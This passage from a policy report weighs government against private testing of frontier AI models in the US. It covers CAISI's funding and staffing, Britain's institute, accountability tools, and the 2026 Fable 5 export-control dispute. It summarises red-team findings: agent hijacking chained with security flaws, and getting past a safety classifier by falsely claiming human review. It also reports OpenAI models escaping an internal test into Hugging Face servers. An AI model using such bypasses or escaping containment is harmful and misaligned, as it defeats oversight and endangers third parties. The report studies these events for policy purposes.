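The staff is correspondingly small. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), a paper for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, reports 20 to 30 full-time employees in March. Most were computer scientists, engineers and machine learning experts who had worked at frontier companies, universities and start-ups. The Institute for Progress estimates that one such specialist costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 specialists and leave almost no money for computers.

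Some of those people have since left. CAISI also has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, so outsiders cannot tell how much the departures have hurt its work.

Nearly everyone who has estimated the cost of government testing wants to spend more on it. The June 2026 House draft bill proposed $100 million a year for the center, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. The most expensive plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which includes high-security computing facilities.

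| Proposal | Annual budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and baseline standards |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | Rapid tests of frontier models, tests of Chinese models, tracking of AI progress |
| Mahmood | $50–100 million | Testing, technical help for other agencies, forecasting, standards |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | Every task in the administration's AI Action Plan that concerns readiness |
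| House draft of June 2026 | $100 million, 2027 to 2029 | A permanent center that writes voluntary standards and receives incident reports |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Tests for catastrophic risks, with secure computing |

The White House wrote its request before Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, and the money it requested would pay for little more than the limited version. Even the full version would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter. Money is therefore the easiest shortage to fix, and CAISI is weak now more because of how Congress and the White House have funded it than because of limits on what a government could do.

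### People and pay

Skilled people are harder to get. According to Mahmood, ordinary federal salaries stop at $195,200, and the few employees on the executive scale can earn at most $250,600. The median software engineer at a leading AI company earns over $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, and hiring is slow. Federal jobs and security clearances normally require US citizenship, which rules out many candidates. Mahmood says most of the AI developers' staff are foreign nationals.

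A private evaluator has none of these restrictions, so it can set its own salaries, hire foreigners and make an offer within days. But it recruits from the same small group of people, and the Institute for Security and Technology argues that a pool of qualified private auditors does not meaningfully exist yet. Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditing, list expanding it quickly without losing quality among the most urgent problems to solve. If a law required private testing next year, there would be a shortage of qualified private auditors too.

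Several existing rules could help the government compete for technical staff. Agencies can use a faster procedure to hire for technical AI jobs until 2028, and the federal personnel office can exempt critical posts from the pay ceiling. The US Tech Force, which brings technologists into agencies for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so many people seem willing to serve temporarily.

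Mahmood also proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. This would be a bad way to staff a testing laboratory, though it might suit an agency that wants help installing software. A reservist could test a model in the spring and work for the company that made it, or for a competitor, in the autumn. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks some movement between AI companies and government is almost unavoidable, since few people elsewhere have the necessary experience, and it wants recusal rules and waiting periods. It also points out that faster hiring does not narrow the pay gap.

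### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can hire good testers despite the pay gap. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has drawn its leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute.

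The institute hired these people without matching industry pay. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, and the top of that range is roughly the ordinary federal pay ceiling in the United States. Salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, but Google DeepMind and other AI companies in London still pay far more than the institute.

The British institute can offer other advantages, such as work on unreleased models from several competing companies, which an employee of one company never sees. Its researchers have priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and it has long-term funding commitments and the prime minister's backing. An American institute could offer much the same if Congress gave it a secure budget. But CAISI has changed its name twice and lost its directors, so candidates have good reason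 to hesitate before joining.

The institute has also published results that others can use. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, in every system they tested. But safeguards had improved. Finding such a jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

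In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that blocks a model's release because of its hacking skills may therefore give defenders only about half a year before a similar model is free to download.

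The institute's main weakness is that no British law requires developers to hand over their models, so it can test only what companies agree to show it, for as long as they agree. Britain has shown that civil servants can be good testers, but not that they could keep testing a company's models if the company wanted them to stop.

### Flaws that developers then fixed

Government testers have found problems that companies had missed. The clearest American case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and browse the web for its user. A CAISI team found two new security flaws in it in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers first thought other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting the flaws. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent, and the combined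 attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

British testers tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, meeting the company's staff about once a week. They sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained the filters. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same.

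Anthropic had a similar experience with the classifiers that screen requests to its models. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the two governments found they could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that flaw, but another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company redesigned the safeguard.

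These accounts come from the companies, which published them on the same day and had reason to please both governments. NIST also publicised them. But the flaws described are specific and do not make the companies look good, so there is little reason to doubt the accounts.

It is less clear that the testers succeeded because they worked for a government. OpenAI gave the British team unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A skilled private team with the same access might have found many of the same problems. Anthropic says governments have particular expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how an attacker might behave, but it also relies on paying outsiders who report flaws,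 because this attracts many different people.

Government testers can also miss flaws, as the Fable 5 jailbreak suggests. Finding a dozen flaws does not show that there are no others, whoever employs the testers.

### Computing power and secrets

A lack of ordinary computing power should not stop either kind of tester, because running a finished model takes far less of it than training one. Computing accounts for only about $6 million of the $84 million Institute for Progress budget.

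Classified computing is much scarcer. Testers need secure machines to check a model's answers against secret weapons data. Mahmood cites US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In 2025 its chief data officer was proud to have obtained 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work, while commercial data centres were installing them by the tens of thousands. A closed model also cannot run on a government's secure machines unless the developer sends the weights there, and many developers would worry about theft.

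Access to secret knowledge is still the strongest reason to use government staff. It isn't safe to tell the public exactly which step in making a pathogen stops most amateurs, so a good test of whether a model helps with that step has to stay secret. A private evaluator without clearances may spend weeks on a question that a weapons specialist could answer in an afternoon.

The government as a whole has this advantage, but CAISI does not automatically share it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the clearances and channels for passing intelligence to CAISI, a Commerce Department office, do not exist in usable form, and that building them may be harder than gathering the intelligence was. Agencies also differ in their access to models. According to the Institute for Progress, the cybersecurity agency CISA still did not have Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to selected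 partners.

People outside the civil service can hold weapons secrets. Private contractors manage the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, and their employees have clearances. A private evaluator's staff could get clearances too, but the process would be slow, and an organisation with many foreign staff could get them for only some of its people. A sensible compromise is for government scientists, with help from the energy and homeland security departments, to write and run the few tests that depend on secrets, regardless of who runs the others.

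### Whether a public team can keep up

Supporters of compulsory testing often compare AI models to medicines. In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said new models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", as Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reported. Opponents see the Food and Drug Administration's slowness as a warning. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, concedes that frontier models appear every few months, while an agency like the FDA can take years to act, or decades if Congress writes the rules too strictly.

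But much of that delay comes from legal procedure and long clinical trials, and a testing laboratory can operate without either. CAISI completed its first 40 evaluations with only about 30 people. Agencies usually slow down when a test result has legal consequences and a company can contest it. A private tester whose findings could block a release would face the same disputes.

The more serious objection is that models change faster than a civil service can hire. By the time an agency has advertised a post, chosen someone and checked their background, the tests that person was hired to run may be out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that the team need not be large, because there are roughly five frontier developers. It contrasts this with FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, which uses private assessors because there are too many services for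 officials to examine. With so few AI developers, the government could do the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent.

A rough calculation partly supports this reply. Suppose five developers each release six important models a year, and testing each model takes ten people four weeks, the upper end of the British schedule for an automated test and a manual follow-up. The work would take 1,200 person-weeks a year. If each tester works 44 weeks a year, the government would need about 27 testers, roughly the number CAISI had in March.

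Running the tests is the smaller part of the job. The Institute for Progress allots $13.7 million a year to running evaluations and monitoring the field, and $24.6 million to developing tests and standards. At $350,000 a person, that would pay for about 39 and 70 people respectively, or about 110 in total, which is close to the size of the British institute's technical staff. A public team that could keep up would therefore be small for a government agency but about four times the size of CAISI.

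Even that may be too few. The Institute for Progress assumes that most tests will last for many years, so the people who build them can move on to other work. NIST has some experience with durable tests. Brookings notes that it has ranked facial recognition software since 2017 by how accurately each product identifies people of different sexes, ages and races. These tests last because whether a photograph shows a given person does not change when the software improves. Tests of frontier models stop being useful much sooner, because models come to answer most of the questions correctly or find ways to cheat. Evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it really solved a problem.

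The number of tests could also grow. If the law covered models that companies use only internally, as the SAFE AI draft would, each developer might have a new version to test every month. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that using both government and private testers might then make sense. AI could do some of the extra work. CAISI's team, for example, used ChatGPT Agent to help find the agent's own flaws.

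The rules can also allow for an agency that falls behind. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology instead suggests a limited extension, so that a staff shortage would delay a release but not block it indefinitely or allow it automatically.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a popular model for AI testing, and Anthropic's June framework borrowed from it. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not do most of the detailed checking. American law has long allowed it to let a manufacturer's own employees examine designs and approve documents on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, its unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA handed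 Boeing more of the certification plans as the project went on, until Boeing had most of them.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. A flight-control system called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

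According to the House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session but did not report it to the agency.

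The FAA's own staff and managers also failed, which weakens the argument for doing the work in-house. The committee described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's engineers, in one case over how well the MAX protected its rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. Their superiors let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

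Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and a manufacturer that interferes with these employees can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate certain work on new or unusual design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions, including those about how pilots will react. The FAA had also taken back the final inspection of each new MAX, but in September 2025 it began returning part of that job to Boeing.

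The case is strongest as evidence against letting a company's own employees certify its product under weak supervision. It is weaker evidence against using an outside evaluator such as METR, whose staff do not work for the developer. It also does not show that the FAA should have done every test itself. The flaw was visible in the design, and a few engineers with full information, enough time and the authority to insist on changes could have caught it. The FAA lacked engineers in that position, and CAISI would too if it had only 30 people to oversee a large private testing industry.

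The rule that Congress chose for new design features would be reasonable for AI. The government would do unfamiliar tests itself until it understood them, then delegate them once they were routine. Hardly any tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models are routine yet, so public employees would do much of the most important testing at first and could hand more of it to private evaluators later.

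## How elected officials hold government testers to account

Tests for new and dangerous capabilities are the most important and the hardest for outsiders to check. Supporters of government testing respond that elected officials can direct, correct or replace the people who run these tests. The value of this oversight depends on the tools officials have, and they used several of them during CAISI's troubles in 2026.

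### The argument from democracy

A test can estimate how often a model guides a hacker through a successful attack, but how much of that danger the public should bear in return for better medicine or cheaper software depends on how people weigh others' safety against those benefits. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would make that judgment for the largest developers. Even a skilled and honest verifier has no better claim to make it than anyone else the model might harm. Government officials have a better claim because the people at risk elected them or their superiors and can vote them out.

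A related argument is that sharing power makes it harder to assign blame. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If a developer, an evaluator and a licensing board all helped approve a model that later caused a disaster, each could blame the others.

Both arguments support public control over the safety standard and the final judgment more than over the test itself. Voters have no special insight into whether a model completed a simulated attack, so someone could accept both arguments and still want METR to run the simulation.

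Opponents reply that elections are too rare and too blunt to control testers. If five developers each release six important models a year, testers will assess 120 models between one presidential election and the next. Voters can respond to all of that work with only one vote for president, which also has to reflect their views on taxes and wars. A president in a second term cannot run again. In November 2026 voters gave Democrats control of Congress, but CAISI will answer to the same president until January 2029.

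Voters also can't punish a failure they never hear about, and much of the testing is secret. The results they do hear about may be too technical for them to judge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls this the "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need experts to manage complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted to this difficulty during the Supreme Court's deliberations on a pollution case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The usual remedy is to make agencies keep records and explain themselves, which can be very slow. In one of Caputo's examples, changing a single number in an air-quality standard took three years and 700,000 public comments, whereas new frontier models appear every few months.

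Testers need some independence from elected officials in reaching technical findings, because officials often care how a test comes out. An administration that has promised an AI boom may not want bad news about an American model.

Polls suggest that Americans want AI tested but don't much trust the government to oversee it. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. About seven in ten said independent experts should run safety tests, far more than named the government or the companies. "Independent experts" could mean METR or scientists in a public laboratory that politicians leave alone.

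In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of respondents had "not too much" or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same about companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly. In another Pew survey, from spring 2025, just over half of Republicans but little more than a third of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. People will probably trust a tester that the president controls more when the president belongs to their party.

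### What officials can do between elections

The fastest way to hold government testers to account is to replace the person in charge. The Commerce Secretary can appoint and dismiss CAISI's director without a Senate vote, because no act of Congress created the post. The Secretary can dismiss a director for missing a danger, but can just as easily dismiss one for finding a danger the administration would rather ignore.

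Congress controls CAISI's funding, so it can expand the office, cut it back or attach conditions to the money, such as a duty to publish results. But budget changes affect the whole organisation, so they are a poor way to correct one bad test, and an office of about 30 people has little to cut.

Laws that expire give Congress more precise leverage. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws, and the White House launched one in July 2026 under the name GOLD EAGLE. It appears to depend on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share such information. Congress has to keep renewing that law. *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a public records lawsuit, quotes a senior official's admission that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Members can therefore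 demand to know how the clearinghouse works before they vote on renewal. Their threat to let the law lapse is only partly credible, though, because a lapse would hurt the people who repair software.

Congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are binding demands for testimony or documents. The majority party usually decides when to use them, and other members have to request information by letter. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses. According to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies sent some information, but less than the members had demanded.

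When Democrats take control in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena both the companies and CAISI. An administration can still resist a subpoena for a long time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not get his testimony until June 2021. A developer that releases six models a year would release about 13 in that time.

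Inspectors general investigate agencies from the inside, and both the Commerce Department and the NSA have one. An inspector general could find out, for example, whether a manager told testers to soften a finding, and report it to the head of the agency and to Congress. Inspectors general cannot order changes, and the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

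The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is further from the president's reach because it works for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. GAO auditors could examine whether CAISI designs its tests well and spends its money sensibly, but their reviews often take a year or more, so they are better at catching a slow decline than a single wrong result. The GAO has also had trouble getting records from the White House. In 2002 a judge dismissed its lawsuit seeking the files of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force.

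Caputo hopes that AI will make oversight easier by letting courts and legislators search a huge record for the assumptions behind a decision. A congressional aide might then check a CAISI report against thousands of pages of test transcripts, if the center handed them over.

The Freedom of Information Act also lets any member of the public request an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. The act does not apply to White House offices whose only job is to advise the president. It also exempts classified information, trade secrets and much internal advice, which together cover most of what a model test produces. Requests are therefore more likely to reveal which companies agreed to be tested, and on what terms, than what their models can do.

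Courts review actions an agency takes against someone, such as blocking a company from releasing a model. They would seldom review an overly favourable test result, because a finding that a model is safe doesn't require anyone to do anything. People harmed by a badly tested model would also struggle to win damages from the government. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court threw out claims that aviation officials had carelessly certified aircraft that later caught fire. The Court reasoned that how thoroughly to inspect was a policy choice that Congress had protected from lawsuits.

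### What binds a private evaluator

Contracts, reputation and liability law hold private evaluators to account. A contract can require particular tests and forbid leaks, but normally only its parties can enforce it, and people harmed by a dangerous model are not parties. Reputation matters more to evaluators that hope to work for many clients.

Liability is the one tool that works better against a private evaluator than against the government. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried a magazine's seal of approval, and a California appeals court let her sue the magazine for endorsing them carelessly. An AI evaluator that certified a model might face similar claims, but it could lose at most its business and its insurance, which is far less than a disaster would cost.

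| What goes wrong | If the tester works for the government | If the tester is private |
|---|---|---|
| The leadership is poor | The Commerce Secretary can replace the director at once | The evaluator's board can replace its managers; a client or licensing authority can only drop the firm |
| The tester misses a danger | Inspectors general and the GAO can investigate; victims can rarely sue | The evaluator loses clients; victims may be able to sue |
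| Someone suppresses a bad result | Congress can subpoena it; a records request may reveal it | The evaluator can publish if its contract allows; Congress can subpoena it |
| The tester leaks a developer's secrets | The employee can face dismissal and prosecution | The developer can sue for breach of contract |
| The standard is too lenient | The president can order a stricter one, or Congress can pass a law | The developer and evaluator can agree on a stricter one, or Congress can pass a law |

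The public has, in principle, more ways to correct a government tester than a private one, but private testers gave it more information in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page account within about six weeks. On the same day, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published their own analysis. After working through about 1,300 transcripts, they found that some 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's framework for reviewing models, which is so secret that outside researchers can't tell whether it tests for this kind of behaviour. The contrast is fair, but OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood to investigate and could have refused them access.

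### CAISI in 2026

CAISI changed leaders twice in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's director. The department said it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It picked Chris Fall instead, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months. A department spokesperson confirmed his departure and said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be acting head (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). Nobody gave a reason for Fall's resignation (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

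Meanwhile the center, CAISI, stopped publishing its evaluations. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News, but Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had written a letter on June 26 about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop. His *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents publication as a way to keep America competitive in AI. The letter went to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so Budd seems to have thought that the decision lay outside it. The center was still not publishing in November.

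The framework for reviewing models under Executive Order 14409 also stayed secret. On August 7 Protect Democracy asked four agencies for its text, the names of the participating companies, and the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners", but not for the classified benchmarks. It sued on September 1 and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

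All of that is on the public record or comes from the departments and litigants themselves, but the more damaging claims rest on unnamed sources. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post story in which people familiar with the matter said that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. They said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The department agrees that it replaced Burns within days, but the accounts differ on who decided and why. A recent employee of a frontier developer does have a conflict of interest when testing its models, though recusal could have dealt with it. Excluding people because their former employer has angered the president would be much harder to defend.

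The Wall Street Journal named Cairncross as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the review framework was complete and unclassified, but that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" it. In November two former officials, who wanted to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

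Critics fear the new reporting line will let the White House alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others think closeness to the president could give a small, neglected office more influence and perhaps more money.

The second reading is plausible, because Britain's AI Security Institute has both the prime minister's backing and far more money. But it also publishes its findings, so a government tester can have political support and still report publicly. In the United States, the extra political weight and money have yet to appear.

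An informal reporting line is also hard to justify under the Supreme Court's theory of presidential control. Hamilton wanted one person in charge so that everyone would know whom to blame. If CAISI formally answers to the Commerce Secretary but takes instructions from a White House office, each can refer questions to the other. A formal transfer to the White House would show more clearly who directs the center, though it might exempt some of its records from the Freedom of Information Act.

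The executive branch got results within days. It replaced one director in a week and silenced the center without a vote. Congress and the public had far less success. More than four months after Budd's letter, the center had not resumed publication, and the lawsuit led to an agreement that the government did not fully honour.

### Whether a testing agency can still be independent

One response is to put the testers beyond the president's control. For 90 years, the legal basis for this was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a reason that the law allowed. The Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt because it considered the commission's work more like that of a legislature or a court than that of the executive. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled what remained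 of that decision.

The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Congress could not avoid this by giving AI testing to the Federal Reserve, whose governors keep their job protection. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) notes that a companion ruling bars Congress from giving the Federal Reserve regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

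The ruling changes little for the three main bills, because they all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, where the president would control it anyway. It matters more to those who want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise private auditors. That board lost part of its protection from presidential control in 2010, when the Supreme Court let the Securities and Exchange Commission dismiss its members at will. The president can now probably dismiss the commissioners at will too, and so could press them to replace the members of an AI board set up the same way.

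Congress can still limit presidential influence indirectly. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval of appointees, a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a supermajority for its decisions. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote requirement would mean the majority needed at least one vote from the other party.

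The president could respond by dismissing both opponents and leaving their seats empty. The commission would then have three members, one short of the four votes it needs to act. Its inaction would block every new model if developers needed approval before a release, but would allow every release if the commission had to issue an order to stop one.

A body that tests models and publishes the results, but cannot order anyone to do anything, has the best legal chance of real independence. The Supreme Court observed in *Slaughter* that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). In *Buckley*, the Court let an election commission with some members appointed by Congress investigate and publish information, but not enforce the law. A testing body with the same limits might even belong to Congress, as the GAO does.

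It is less certain that such a body could compel a developer to hand over a model. According to the majority, an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", and a compulsory test might fit that description. Without the power to compel, testers independent of the president would still need developers' permission to test their models.

Testers may also be less protected from dismissal than before. Caputo notes that a February 2026 rule, put into effect by an executive order in June, created a category of career posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will, with no right of appeal. The category is aimed at posts that influence policy, so it might cover someone who decides what score counts as dangerous, but probably not someone who only runs tests.

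### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has more power over developers than CAISI and is much harder for voters to influence. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint outside experts to do it, if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a serious EU-wide risk. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code.

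The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include refusing access for an evaluation. Under the act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The act does not require prior approval, so a developer can release a model without waiting for an evaluation.

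The office's officials answer to the commissioners, whom national governments nominate and the European Parliament approves as a group. Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, so voting out the commissioner responsible for a bad AI test would also mean voting out those in charge of trade and farming. Dismissal requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and a motion in July 2025 failed by 360 votes to 175. European courts offer a more targeted check, since they can cancel or change a fine. Citizens can request documents under an EU law similar to the American one, though it too protects commercial secrets.

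This distance has advantages. EU staff rules protect permanent officials from dismissal for political reasons, and a new government in France or Germany does not gain control of the testers. But the AI Office is not independent of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. A commissioner who wanted to spare a European company, or to avoid a quarrel with Washington, could leave a model untested. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model but cannot make the office test it.

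## The danger of concentrated state control

Officials can fail to test a dangerous model, but they can also misuse safety tests to favour one company, punish another or decide what a model may say. The United States has no compulsory testing law, yet in 2026 its government suspended two of Anthropic's models and barred the company from defence work. Those disputes offer some evidence of how officials behave when few rules limit them.

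### How a safety test becomes a means of control

A state could turn testing into control in four steps:

1. Officials learn what an unreleased model can do before anyone else outside the developer. Testers often get versions without safeguards, and a strong model may show them software flaws that nobody has repaired. A civilian agency would probably report those flaws, but an intelligence agency might keep some for spying.
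2. Officials decide who else gets the model. They might choose banks and power companies that need to repair their systems, or they might choose firms that support the president.
3. Officials delay a developer that criticises the government or competes with a company they favour. They don't have to refuse permission, because they can always ask for one more test.
4. Officials widen the meaning of "safety" until it covers opinions. A ban on help with weapons grows into a ban on "harmful misinformation", and then into a ban on criticising the government.

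Officials need only access to a model to learn its capabilities before the public does. To delay the model or choose who else gets it, they need the power to block its release or punish a company that releases it anyway. They can test a model's opinions without that power, but the developer has little reason to change the model unless failing the test could mean losing, for example, permission to release it or a government contract.

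The power to delay a model's release is especially easy to abuse. Suppose a new model earns its developer $50 million a week more than the old one. A regulator could cost the company $400 million by holding the model back for eight weeks. If a court would take longer than that to intervene, the company has a financial reason to accept any demand that costs less, even an improper one.

### The suspension of Fable 5

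On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Anthropic's models for cyber defence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

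On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials to say its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes, and would say only that there was a "national security threat".

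At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

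Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown agrees in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services.

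The legal authority for the letter was doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

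The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by distillation, or training a new model on a huge number of another model's answers. But the same rules let a company share a program's machine-readable form with foreigners in the United States, even though a patient engineer could partly reconstruct the original code from it. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

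The government gave several reasons for its order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports officials' claims that the jailbreak had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more dangerous model and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks says the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a separate concern about Chinese access to Mythos.

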